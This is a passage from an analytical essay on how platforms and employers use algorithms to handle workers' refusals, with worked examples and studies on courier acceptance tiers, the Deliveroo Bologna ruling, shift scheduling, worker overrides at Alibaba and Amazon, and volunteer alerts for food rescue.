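| Uber Eats Pro Platinum or Diamond | 50%, or 70% in some markets | 10, or 6 |
| Trip duration and direction (Uber drivers) | 85% | 3 |

Suppose Ana gets 20 offers a day and declines 8, so her acceptance rate is 60 per cent. A pay tier that requires 70 per cent would allow her 6 refusals. If couriers in that tier earn €14 an hour and everyone else earns €11, her 2 extra refusals cost her €24 over an eight-hour day, or €12 each. At €11 an hour she earns €88 for her 12 deliveries, a little over €7 each. Each extra refusal therefore costs her more than the delivery would have earned.

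Ana loses the whole €24 at her seventh refusal, which the average does not show. The other seven cost her nothing. A courier who has already refused six offers by mid-afternoon has a strong reason to accept the next one, even if it takes her along a road she thinks is unsafe. Expired offers can also affect a courier's tier. If three of Ana's eight recorded refusals were offers that ran out while she was mending a tyre, she accepted 12 of the 17 offers she saw. That is 71 per cent, enough for the higher tier.

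The penalty is also out of proportion to the harm. In the earlier example, Ana's refusal added five minutes of riding, worth about 92 cents at €11 an hour, and left the curry waiting seven minutes longer. An operator might reasonably add something for the annoyed customer, but a €12 penalty would still be hard to justify.

Accepting a job to protect an acceptance rate can also hurt a courier. If Ana takes a nine-kilometre trip on her bicycle and the soup arrives cold, the customer may give her a bad rating. DoorDash warns in the Colorado document that couriers whose customer rating falls below a threshold may lose opportunities or their account.

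A different scoring formula can reduce the penalty for declining offers without abolishing the tiers. DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible* describes a score out of 100, with up to 25 points for acceptance, 35 for completion, 30 for punctuality and 10 for customer ratings. Platinum, the top tier, starts at 75 points, so a courier with full marks on the other three measures could reach it with no points for acceptance.

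Few couriers earn every point on the other three components, though. One who earns 90 per cent of them has 67.5 points and needs another 7.5 from acceptance. If points rise in proportion to the acceptance rate, that courier has to accept 30 per cent of offers and can still refuse most of them. The composite score is a clear improvement on a hard 70 per cent cut-off.

### Rankings that learn from refusals

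An operator can use refusals to predict which jobs a person wants. If Ana, a courier, declines every delivery up the steep hill, the program can stop offering her those and offer her deliveries on flat routes instead. She gets fewer pointless offers, and the people on the hill get a courier sooner.

The same data can also be used to punish her by reducing her chances of getting jobs she would gladly have done. If she gets fewer flat deliveries after refusing the hill, and demand and her working hours haven't changed, the system is penalizing her for refusing.

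A program can favour couriers who rarely refuse work even if nobody intends it to. Suppose it assigns each order to the courier with the shortest expected pick-up time, including a two-minute delay for a refusal, multiplied by the probability that the courier refuses. Ana is 5 minutes away and accepts 60 per cent of offers, so her expected time is 5.8 minutes. Ben is 5.5 minutes away and accepts 90 per cent, so his is 5.7 minutes, and he gets the order although Ana is closer.

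- Ana: 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.8 minutes
- Ben: 5.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.7 minutes

The program offers the job to Ben, although Ana is closer. An engineer could defend every step, since customers get their food slightly sooner. But Ana now gets less work because she refuses more offers, and no rule or policy document mentions this.

The effect can then reinforce itself. Suppose Ana accepts 90 per cent of short deliveries and 30 per cent of long ones. When half her offers are short, she accepts 60 per cent overall. Once the program starts sending the popular short deliveries to Ben, perhaps only a fifth of her offers are short, and her overall rate falls to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42 per cent. Her preferences haven't changed, but she looks less reliable in the data, so the program ranks her even lower.

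One remedy is to estimate acceptance separately for each kind of job. For a short delivery, Ana's expected time is then 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.2 minutes, and the software offers her the job. Another is to make refusals quick. If a one-tap "no" delays the order by 15 seconds instead of two minutes, Ana's expected time is 5.1 minutes even with the crude 60 per cent estimate, and Ben's is just over 5.5. When refusals cause so little delay, a person's likelihood of refusing has little effect on whether the software offers them the job.

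Separate estimates may leave Ben with all the long trips that Ana doesn't want. If those trips pay badly, he is being punished for saying yes. The operator can prevent this by paying more for them.

Predictions also become outdated. A courier who refused evening work while she had a newborn may want it a year later, so the app should show her what it has inferred and let her correct it. It should also give refusals less weight as they age.

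On freelance marketplaces, where clients search for someone to hire, the same thing can happen through the order of the search results. Wang (2026) explains in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that a score based on past jobs affects where freelancers appear in Upwork searches. She cites 2019 research by Alex Wood and colleagues, which found that rankings steered work away from lower-rated freelancers even though they kept their accounts. Those rankings reflected ratings, so the research doesn't show the effect of refusals, but a ranking that included refusals could also take work away from freelancers without closing their accounts.

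A freelancer in that position sees only an empty calendar. Wang points out that demand may have fallen, clients may want something else, or the platform may have changed the ranking. She suggests recording the date, job category and available work for each change in ranking or eligibility. With these records, an operator could check whether a person's offers dropped after several refusals in a row.

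Predicted behaviour can affect pay as well as ranking. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), Uber's London fares have depended since 2023 partly on the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel.

### Deliveroo's booking tiers

The food delivery company Deliveroo once ran a system in Italy that let riders decline every offer but could take away most of their work if they were unavailable. Three trade unions sued, and a labour court in Bologna ruled against the company on 31 December 2020.

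The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* describes a system in which riders could book the following week's sessions every Monday. The 15 per cent with the best scores got into the calendar at 11 a.m., the next 25 per cent at 3 p.m. and everybody else at 5 p.m. The score had two parts. Reliability fell if a rider booked a session and didn't log in during its first 15 minutes, and participation depended on how often the rider was available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings.

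Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, said he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first group, between 13 and 17 in the second and one or two in the third. Late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent, which moved him from the second group to the third and, by his figures, reduced his work by at least eleven hours a week.

Deliveroo denied that late cancellations affected the score, but its website warned riders that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower their statistics. The company never told the court how it calculated the score, and the judge counted this against Deliveroo because only it had the information.

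The company also argued that a sick or striking rider could protect her score by logging in and declining every order. But the app only let riders log in from inside the zone they had booked, so a sick rider would have had to travel there to avoid a penalty.

The judge found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if no harm is intended. Deliveroo had stressed that it neither knew nor wanted to know why a rider cancelled. The judge saw this as the problem, because the system treated a rider who stayed away on a whim the same as one who was on strike, ill, disabled or caring for a sick child.

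Deliveroo's staff could restore a rider's statistics after an accident that kept her from working consecutive shifts, or after a website crash. The judge concluded that the company could take reasons into account and had chosen to ignore the others.

The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website. It didn't order changes to the booking system because the company had already abolished the tiers on 2 November 2020. In a reply reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against discriminatory rider ranking algorithm*, Deliveroo stressed that its riders had no obligation to accept work. Riders in Bologna had also been free to decline single offers, but that hadn't helped Prisco.

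The ruling is limited because it comes from one court in a summary procedure and concerns booked sessions rather than declined offers. The judge didn't object to encouraging riders to cancel early, and the reasoning doesn't protect somebody who stays at home because she doesn't feel like working. Its strength is that it applied to riders whatever their employment status. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, suggests that anti-discrimination law may therefore protect workers of disputed status more effectively than other routes.

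The decision is consistent with the principle that self-employed people don't have to give reasons, because an operator needs to know why a courier cancelled only if it wants to attach a consequence. If a cancellation lowers her score, the operator must be prepared to hear her reasons and to handle private information about her health and family. Removing the penalty is simpler for both sides.

### What the law protects

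California voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020. The measure makes app-based drivers independent contractors if the companies meet several conditions (Counsel Stack, *California § 7451*, 2020). According to the opinion in *Castellanos v State of California*, a lawsuit over the measure, one condition is that a company does not require drivers to accept any specific request to have access to the app.

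The condition protects a driver from deactivation for turning down a particular ride, but it doesn't cover the quality of her next offers, her fares or what the app shows her. A company can comply and still give better work to drivers who accept more. Uber has announced a version of its revised tiers for California.

Seattle's law goes further. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance*, an overview of the law that took effect on 13 January 2024, lists a right to use the platform with no limits except those for health and safety, and protection against penalties. Uber's notice to couriers in the city also lists flexibility about when they are available.

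The city's detailed rules deal with what happens after a courier has accepted a job. She may cancel "with cause" in four situations:

- The offer was substantially inaccurate, for example because it left out several flights of stairs.
- The job needs the customer, who is absent or doesn't reply.
- Something unforeseen, such as a breakdown or a closed road, makes it impracticable to finish on time.
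- She complains in good faith of sexual harassment or discrimination during the job.

The app must let a courier who cancels state her reason. The company then normally has to review it for at least 72 hours and reach a decision within 120. It can decide that she had no cause only on clear and convincing evidence, and it may not deactivate her for the cancellation in the meantime. If she had cause, she still gets the minimum pay for her time and distance up to that point. Ana's flooded underpass would count as cause, so Seattle's rules settle a question that the ILO's new convention leaves open. A courier who cancels without cause loses the minimum pay, but the company can't charge her a fee.

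Companies often describe tiers as rewards, but losing one can still be a penalty. Ana loses the same €3 an hour whether the operator calls it a bonus for accepting offers or a deduction for refusing them. The label matters even less when the reward is priority, because well-paid orders on a Friday evening are limited and moving one courier up the queue moves others down. A cash bonus needn't reduce what other couriers are offered, but it still means that refusing costs a courier money.

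Uber has assured drivers that, apart from the trip details, their acceptance rate has no effect on the trips they receive. That assurance is harder to maintain under its revised scheme, which includes an acceptance rate among the criteria for Gold status and promises higher-status drivers more priority.

Wang notes that the EU's Platform Work Directive covers restrictions on access to assignments as well as closed accounts. A courier who gets very few offers because of a ranking may have a claim even though her account is still open, at least in countries that have adopted the directive.

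### Reliability without a penalty

Operators have good reasons to care about refusals. Customers wait while an offer passes from one courier to the next, and operators can't promise a delivery time without knowing roughly how many couriers will be working. Cameron found that some drivers decline several rides in a row to raise the price. Deliveroo correctly told the Bologna court that early cancellations helped other riders, who could take the freed sessions.

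Each of these problems has a remedy that leaves the courier's future work alone.

| Problem | Design without a refusal penalty |
|---|---|
| Customers wait while offers go unanswered | A one-tap "no". After two refusals, offer the job to several couriers at once. |
| People keep getting jobs they never want | Filters for distance, area and store that every courier can set. |
| Nobody takes the long trips | Higher pay for long trips, shown to everyone nearby at the same time. |
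| Too few couriers on Friday evenings | A guaranteed hourly rate for couriers who commit to a particular session. |
| Couriers book sessions and don't appear | A reminder the day before, free cancellation and a waiting list. |
| Couriers abandon meals they have accepted | A separate record of cancellations without good cause. A person looks at repeated cases. |

Showing a higher price to everyone at once also discourages strategic refusal. A courier who turns down €6 to hold out for €8 can't count on getting the job if five others see the €8 offer too. If all six hold out, €6 was probably too little for the job.

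The guaranteed session resembles a tier, but the consequences of refusing end when the session does. Suppose the operator pays €3 an hour extra from 7 to 9 p.m. on Fridays to couriers who agree to take nearly every offer in those two hours. If Ana agrees, she can earn €6 more, and if she refuses too often, she loses only that €6. Under the 70 per cent tier, declining a job at eleven on a Tuesday morning could lower her pay for the entire day. The operator still gets reliability when it needs it.

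Sessions that require couriers to accept nearly every job for two hours carry two risks. An operator could cut the basic rate until nobody can afford to stay out, which would make the sessions compulsory in practice, so a contract or collective agreement should fix that rate. The requirement is also legal evidence that the courier is an employee. Some operators will dislike this, but an operator that needs people to accept every job at set hours can employ them.

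The operator in Ana's example could start with the cheaper steps. It could stop counting expired offers today, and could replace the 70 per cent cut-off with a score based on completed deliveries. It could then compare waiting times in a few districts with and without the acceptance rule for a month. If customers wait only a few seconds longer in the districts without the rule, then the rule was costing Ana €24 a day for a very small reduction in waiting time.

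## Scheduling and directing employees

A shop assistant can't decline a Saturday shift the way a courier can decline a delivery, but an operator can still give employees a say. It can ask for their preferences before publishing the rota, let them trade shifts afterwards, and allow them to do a task differently from the software's instructions.

### How software draws up a rota

Scheduling software treats a rota as a long list of yes-or-no decisions. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if worker *i* takes shift *j* and 0 if not, and let cᵢⱼ be the cost of that choice. The cost may be a wage, or a score for how much the worker dislikes the shift. The program looks for the decisions that

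minimise Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

over all workers and shifts, while obeying rules such as these:

- Every shift has somebody on it: Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each shift *j*.
- Nobody works two shifts that are too close together: xᵢⱼ + xᵢₖ ≤ 1 for any such pair *j* and *k*.

*An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) traces the approach to George Dantzig, who in 1954 proposed listing every possible shift, with its start time, length and breaks, as a separate option.

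Suppose a shop needs one person on each of six weekend shifts. Four employees score every shift from 0 (happy to work it) to 10 (would hate it). Nobody may work more than three shifts or two in a row, so someone who works Friday evening can't work Friday morning or Saturday morning.

| | Fri morning | Fri evening | Sat morning | Sat evening | Sun morning | Sun evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
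| Tom | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Priya | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Lena | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Omar | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

The lowest scores in the six columns add up to 14, so no rota can have a smaller total. Giving each shift to the person who minds it least happens to obey both rules, so the program stops at that rota, which gives Priya all three evenings.

Priya dislikes evenings only a little less than her colleagues do, and the formula counts each point of her dissatisfaction the same, whether it is her first or her thirteenth. An operator can instead ask for the rota that is least bad for the worst-off worker. The program then minimises a number *z*, with the extra rule that no worker's total may exceed *z*. Somebody has to work Saturday evening and nobody scores it below 5, so *z* can't be less than 5. One rota achieves a *z* of 5.

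| Goal | Tom | Priya | Lena | Omar | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total dissatisfaction | Fri morning (0) | All three evenings (13) | Sat morning (0) | Sun morning (1) | 14 | 13 |
| Least for the worst-off worker | All three mornings (3) | Sat evening (5) | Fri evening (5) | Sun evening (5) | 18 | 5 |

The second rota's total is four points higher, and Priya's share is eight points lower. Most managers would probably choose it if they saw both, but the software normally shows only the rota its formula selected.

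An operator can also combine the goals by minimising the total plus *w* times the worst-off worker's score. In this example the program picks the first rota if *w* is below 0.5 and the second if it is above. A person has to choose *w*, because no calculation can supply the right value. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (2026) describes how a municipal water utility chose its weights. The system's developers had no prices for the various preferences, so they gave fairness much larger weights than managers' own wishes, tried several sets of weights on real data, and kept the set whose rosters operational staff found acceptable. This procedure is sensible if the people who work the shifts are among those judging the rosters.

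The utility's formula has no penalty for scheduling people on days they asked to have off, so these requests don't affect the roster unless a separate rule protects them. An employee filling in a request form has no way to know this. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2025) presents hospital software that lets doctors mark a particular duty "impossible" instead of unwelcome, but doesn't let them do the same for a whole week's duties. Operators should tell staff which of their entries the software treats as rules and which only affect a roster's score.

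Bus and rail companies often avoid scores by rotating everybody through the same work. *The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (2025) studies how many extra workers such rotas can require. Rotation has another drawback. If the four shop employees took turns at the second rota's four sets of shifts, the average weekend would score about 22 points, because Tom would work evenings he hates on three weekends out of four. But nobody could accuse the manager of favouritism or gain by exaggerating.

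Employees can exaggerate their scores. If Lena had given Friday evening a 9, the worst-off rule would have moved that shift to Tom or Omar. Giving everyone the same number of points to spread across the shifts discourages this, since points given to Friday evening aren't available for Sunday. The operator can also carry totals forward, so that whoever had the worst weekend gets first consideration next time.

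### Declined shifts and swaps

Suppose the shop publishes the second rota, and then Lena says she can't work Friday evening. In the formula, her refusal fixes the variable x for Lena and Friday evening at zero. The program can then respond in several ways.

The system could give the shift to Priya, which changes only one assignment but raises her score from 5 to 9. It could have Lena and Omar trade evenings, which changes two assignments and leaves both of them at 6. It could also recalculate the whole schedule. The worst-off worker's score would again be 6 at best, but the schedules with the lowest total score would give three or four of the six shifts to different people, so Tom might lose all his mornings because Lena has a wedding to attend.

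To prevent this, an operator can add a penalty for every shift that changes hands after publication. The program should also offer any new shift rather than assign it, as some American cities already require for added hours. If Omar declines too, the program fixes another variable at zero and solves again. Eventually there may be no solution left, and a manager has to find more staff or run the shop short-handed.

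Lena and Omar could have arranged the trade themselves. The software would only have to check that every shift is still covered and that neither of them works two in a row. It shouldn't block the swap just because the scores get worse. Omar scored Friday evening 6 and Sunday evening 5, so he ends up with the shift he scored lower, but his plans may have changed, or he may be doing Lena a favour. The program doesn't need his reason, and it shouldn't lower his score for Friday evenings without asking him, or one favour could become a regular assignment.

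### Stable schedules at Gap

The best evidence on giving shop staff more control comes from the American clothing chain Gap. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports that head office used to set each store's weekly hours from a sales forecast, and a program then assigned those hours to employees who had said they were available. Many managers rewrote the resulting rota by hand because the program did not account for skill. To reuse a rota that had worked well, they had to override the software every week.

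The experiment ran in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores introduced a package of changes and nine served as a comparison. Three of the nineteen had already tested the ideas in a pilot, so random assignment covered only the other 25. Both groups already published rotas two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, which a store could cancel a few hours before they began. The package added:

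- an app for swapping shifts without a manager's involvement
- more regular start and end times
- similar shifts for each person from week to week
- a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- extra staff at set times in the 13 stores that seemed to need them

*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the journal article on the experiment, found that productivity rose by 5.1 per cent, because sales went up by 3.3 per cent and labour fell by 1.8 per cent. The 2018 report gave a larger figure, a 7 per cent increase in median sales, but the article's estimates are safer to use because they compare all the stores according to the group they started in, however well each store carried out the changes.

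The schedules changed only modestly. At the peak, 66 per cent of an employee's shifts fell at the same time of day in the stores with the package, compared with 62 per cent in the others. Because the package combined five changes, nobody can tell how much the swap app contributed. The experiment still undermines the common assumption that retailers must choose between sales and employees' control over their time.

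About 62 per cent of part-timers who had the app used it to post or pick up a shift. Colleagues took 72 per cent of shifts posted at least a week ahead, but only half of those posted one to three days ahead and 30 per cent of those posted less than a day ahead. Of the survey respondents, 71 per cent said they worked the shift themselves when nobody took it.

A shift-swap app is no substitute for sick leave. An employee who wakes up with a fever has the worst chance of finding cover and can't work the shift if no one takes it. The app suits people who could work but would rather be somewhere else. For illness, a separate button should notify the manager and make the employer responsible for finding cover.

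The app also reduced employees' hours. In weeks when they used it, they worked on average an hour less than originally scheduled, although about half of the part-timers wanted more work. An operator could offer each posted shift first to colleagues who have asked for more hours.

Many of the last-minute schedule changes were not caused by staff or shoppers. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours. Managers blamed head office for much of the rest, citing late changes to promotions, wrong information about deliveries and visits by executives. An operator that wants fewer declined shifts might do better to change its promotions less often.

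### Whether staff find software fairer than a manager

Employees who suspect that their manager has favourites may prefer to have a machine assign their work. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* tested this in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers use lists to collect goods from shelves. According to WashU Olin, the business school of Washington University in St. Louis, a random half of the workers got their lists from a machine. The other half got them from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm, so the only difference was where the workers thought their lists came from.

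*The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, an article in McGill University's Delve, describes a study of 4,486 lists. Workers who got their lists from an algorithm considered the process fairer and were between 15.56 and 17.86 per cent more efficient, according to the article. Professor Bai, one of the researchers, attributes the gain to the improved sense of fairness.

That is a large effect for a change in appearances, but an operator can't infer from it whether the algorithm's assignments are fair, since both groups worked from the same algorithm. The effect may also depend on what workers compare the machine with. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that studies of AI management have produced conflicting results, and that gains tend to appear when people value impartiality and expect bias from human managers.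 A team that already trusts its manager may therefore see no gain.

A newer experiment with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, reported in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026), changed the assignments themselves. The agency's legal analysts prepare cases against polluting firms under strict deadlines. The researchers randomly assigned 56 analysts to receive cases chosen by an algorithm and 39 to receive cases chosen by managers. Together, the analysts handled 1,405 cases.

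The algorithm's analysts were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by the end of the year, a deadline that roughly 40 per cent of all cases met. The difference is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and without adjustments for the characteristics of the analysts and cases, it could easily be due to chance.

The explanation is fairly convincing, though. Managers tended to give difficult cases to experienced analysts, whose cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than other analysts' cases. Under the algorithm, the difference was 3 points. Analysts who got their cases from the algorithm fell behind mainly on complex cases and finished simple ones about as often as the managers' group. The algorithm evened out workloads, but this brought no visible benefit, even in teams where managers had shared out cases unequally.

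Collecting goods from shelves is fairly uniform work, so a warehouse probably loses little if the wrong person gets a picking list. Legal cases vary a lot, and so do lawyers. An operator should expect more from automatic assignment where tasks are alike, and should let managers correct the software's assignments where they aren't. The Peruvian agency didn't test that combination, but it did test a milder use of software, which showed a suggested completion date on some case files. The dates raised on-time completion by about 4 points, though this estimate is equally uncertain, and the gain was concentrated among cases that managers had assigned.

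### Departing from an instruction

Employees who accept an assignment may still override the software's instructions for doing it. Alibaba's packing software tells workers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that on the whole this slowed them down.

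The study separates two reasons packers depart from the software's instructions. Sometimes a packer knows something the software doesn't and finds a better solution. In other cases the instruction is too fiddly, and a packer who can't or won't follow it precisely might take a bigger box instead of working out how to fit nine items into a smaller one.

The average time saved by overrides can mislead. Suppose an informed override saves 20 seconds and an override of a fiddly instruction wastes 10. If a share *q* of overrides are informed, the average saving is 20*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 30*q* − 10 seconds. When *q* is a quarter, overrides waste 2.5 seconds on average. A manager who saw only that figure might ban them all, and would lose the 20 seconds that every fourth one saves.

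Alibaba took a better approach, using a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move into a larger box and adjusted the instructions for them in advance. In a large experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and their average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Even the overrides that wasted time showed which instructions people found hard to carry out.

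Good advice also doesn't help if workers don't follow it. Kohei Kawaguchi, an economist, built an algorithm that chose which drinks to stock in vending machines around Tokyo. According to a summary from the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023), it raised revenue in simulations but not in a field experiment, because on average the workers who filled the machines didn't follow it. Their main reason was that the advice meant more work, according to an earlier HKUST summary (2022). The best performers were the most likely to ignore it.

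Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict how new products would sell and used their forecasts as the algorithm's starting point. This helped only slightly, but it reversed the pattern among workers, making high performers more likely to follow the advice. Neither summary gives the size of the effects. The result fits the Gap managers' complaints, since people who know their job well have the most to lose from software that ignores what they know.

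Experts' overrides aren't always improvements. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews evidence for and against them. Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used their own judgement alongside a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. The gap between investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the algorithm alone. Another study found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. A right to override is most useful to people who have their own information and time to use it.

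### Hidden overrides at Amazon

Packers at Alibaba openly departed from the system by taking a larger box, so the company could count how often they did this. Workers in Amazon's American warehouses tend to do so secretly. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research in workers' online communities and on interviews with 16 workers, each from a different warehouse.

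Scanners record what each worker handles and how long they take between items. Managers compare the resulting hourly rate with a target, and workers who miss it can face discipline or dismissal. The software also chooses the route a worker walks to collect goods, and it has no button for declining a route. Some workers in effect refuse routes with widely spaced items by logging out. They wait about five minutes until the system gives the route to a colleague, who doesn't know why they got it, and then log back in, hoping for a better one.

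One Amazon worker described how he shelves ten copies of a book. The system expects him to scan a copy, shelve it, scan the shelf, and repeat for each copy. Instead, he scans one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelves the whole pile at once. This may well be a better method, but Amazon's data show only that he shelves single books very fast, so the company can't teach the method to others or fix the miscounts it might cause.

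Workers hide such tricks because the record counts against them. A pause of a few minutes between scans appears as "time off task", and the worker has to explain it to a manager, who can clear the entry. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it means instant dismissal. Another complained that conveyor belt stoppages counted against her.

Managers can correct these mistakes, but workers said it helps to be on good terms with them. One man whose hour of work was recorded as a break got it fixed easily but doubted that everyone would. The software measures everyone the same way, but corrections depend on personal favour, a problem Alibaba's workers thought a machine had solved.

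The interviewees came from online communities and were mostly in their twenties, and none was a manager. Their accounts can't show how common the tricks are or how Amazon would explain its rules. But they do show why a worker who knows a better way might keep quiet about it, which the experiments couldn't.

### Rules for overrides

An operator should first decide which instructions are binding. Legal rest periods and two-person lifts should be, although anyone may stop when the work becomes dangerous. Most walking routes, packing sequences and box sizes can be advice. The screen should show workers which instructions are binding and which are advice.

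A worker should be able to override advice with one tap, and the override should take effect immediately. She can choose a reason from a short list, such as "item doesn't fit", "too complicated", "unsafe" or "other", but the software should accept the override even if she skips the question. Asking for a paragraph of explanation would teach people to override the advice without telling anyone.

The log should contain the instruction, the information behind it, what the worker did and why, and the result. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of software for college advisers, similarly recommends keeping both the algorithm's output and an account of how people used it. If the log holds only the result, an engineer sees a parcel in a large box and can't tell that the software had specified a small one.

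Missing records can also distort the software's later advice. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers who distrusted an algorithm's staffing levels and found loopholes to add hours. Their constant overriding seemed to keep the system from working properly. If a manager books two extra people under another task and the shift goes well, the records show a good shift at the original staffing level, and the software recommends that level again the next week.

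A log of overrides won't work if it is also used to discipline workers. A packer who loses a bonus for each override has good reason to work around the system instead. The operator should keep overrides out of automatic ratings and pay, and have a manager look at a person's record only when there is a pattern to explain.

| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Many workers override the same instruction and finish faster | The software's data are wrong or out of date | Correct the data and change the instruction |
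| Many workers override the same instruction and finish more slowly | The instruction is too complicated | Simplify it |
| One worker overrides instructions that others follow | Injury, missing training, habit or a better method | A manager watches and asks before deciding |
| Managers rewrite the rota in the same way every week | A rule is missing, for example about skills | Add the rule, after checking the edits for favouritism |
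| Hardly anyone overrides anything | Good instructions, or fear | Ask staff anonymously and look for workarounds |

Comparing times in the log is not enough, because workers tend to override instructions for awkward packages, which would have taken longer anyway. Before changing an instruction permanently, the operator can test the new version on a random half of orders, as Alibaba did. If the old version is faster, the operator can reasonably insist on it, but should show the packers the figures.

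## Calling on volunteers

Volunteers, unlike employees, can turn down any job, and most do so by not answering the alert. A charity that relies on them has to find someone willing without asking so many people so often that they stop reading its messages.

### How a food donation finds a driver

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, moves surplus food from shops and restaurants to community organisations. *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the charity handles a donation. A dispatcher phones possible recipients until one takes the food, then posts the trip in an app that shows both addresses and the type and weight of the food. The app alerts volunteers within five miles of the donor. If nobody has claimed the trip after 15 minutes, it alerts every volunteer who hasn't blocked that time slot. If the trip is still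 unclaimed an hour before the pick-up deadline, the dispatcher starts phoning regular volunteers.

Nobody claimed about 15 per cent of the trips in the researchers' data (672 of 4,574). The phone calls are an unreliable backup. After consulting the dispatcher, the researchers assumed that the calls work 40 per cent of the time.

The researchers then used the old records to estimate what would have happened with different timings. In one promising scheme, the first circle was slightly larger and the dispatcher stepped in about half an hour before the deadline instead of an hour. This would have needed 24 per cent fewer interventions and only 2 per cent more alerts, presumably because some volunteers come forward without a phone call if they have more time.

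The charity adopted new timings in February 2020. Over the next three weeks, volunteers claimed 88 per cent of trips, up from 84 per cent, and the number of alerts fell by a fifth, according to *AI for Food Rescue* (Fang, 2024), lecture slides by one of the researchers. Fang warns that other things may have changed at the same time.

### How many people to alert

Suppose the app alerts *n* people and each independently accepts with probability *p*. The chance that nobody accepts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person accepts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how many alerts the operator needs to send.

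| Chance that each person accepts | Alerts for a 90% chance that someone comes | Alerts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

Each extra alert adds less than the one before. If each alert has a 10 per cent chance of being accepted, the first ten give a 65 per cent chance that at least one volunteer accepts, the next ten raise it to 88 per cent, and another ten to 96 per cent.

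Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many, makes this worse. If it halves *p* from 10 to 5 per cent, the operator needs 45 alerts instead of 22. In a charity with 200 volunteers and ten trips a day, each volunteer would then get more than two alerts a day on average, up from about one. The extra alerts cause more fatigue, so an operator that alerts more people when no one responds can lower the response rate further.

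Actual response rates can be far lower than those in the table. Fang reports that 412 Food Rescue's first wave of alerts went to 964 people on average and included the eventual driver in 43.9 per cent of cases. About one in 2,200 of these alerts therefore went to the person who made the trip.

The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes volunteers decide independently, when bad weather can discourage all of them at once. Suppose the weather is bad one day in five, and each volunteer accepts with probability 12 per cent on a normal day but only 2 per cent on a bad one. The average is still 10 per cent, but 22 alerts bring at least one volunteer 82 per cent of the time instead of 90, and only 36 per cent of the time in bad weather. Alerting a few more people helps little on those days, so the operator needs a backup that doesn't rely on volunteers.

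### Choosing whom to alert

An operator can send fewer alerts if it sends them to the right people. Manshadi and Rodilitz (2020), in *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing*, studied this with Food Rescue U.S., another American charity. Its volunteers claimed about 78 per cent of trips before the day of collection without prompting. The charity sent alerts only for the rest, and many of its local managers alerted the same person at most once a week.

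Under that limit, the app can't alert a volunteer again for a week after each alert. Suppose a volunteer has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a supermarket run on Monday and a 50 per cent chance of accepting a bakery run near her home on Thursday. If the app alerts her on Monday, she will probably refuse, and it can't ask her on Thursday. The app should wait unless someone else is very likely to take the bakery run. Manshadi and Rodilitz's method makes this comparison for every volunteer, using past records to predict which trips will be left unclaimed and which volunteers tend to accept them.

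In simulations with data from three locations, their method completed clearly more trips than the managers' usual practice of alerting a few eligible people more or less at random, and did at least as well as always choosing the person most likely to respond. The method completed 24 per cent more trips when volunteers ignored alerts for exactly a week after each one than when they ignored them for a random period averaging a week. Software can plan around a pause it knows about, so a volunteer who sets one helps the operator.

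412 Food Rescue's researchers trained a model to predict who would claim each trip. On past data, the 964 people it picked for each trip included the eventual driver 72.7 per cent of the time. But it picked the same 446 volunteers for nearly every trip, including 39 of the 50 most active, and the researchers feared that these volunteers would get annoyed and delete the app. They capped alerts at six per person per day, which lowered the model's success rate from 72.7 to 64.5 per cent.

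In May and June 2022, the researchers ran a randomised trial across Greater Pittsburgh, comparing the model with the old rule of alerting whoever was nearby.

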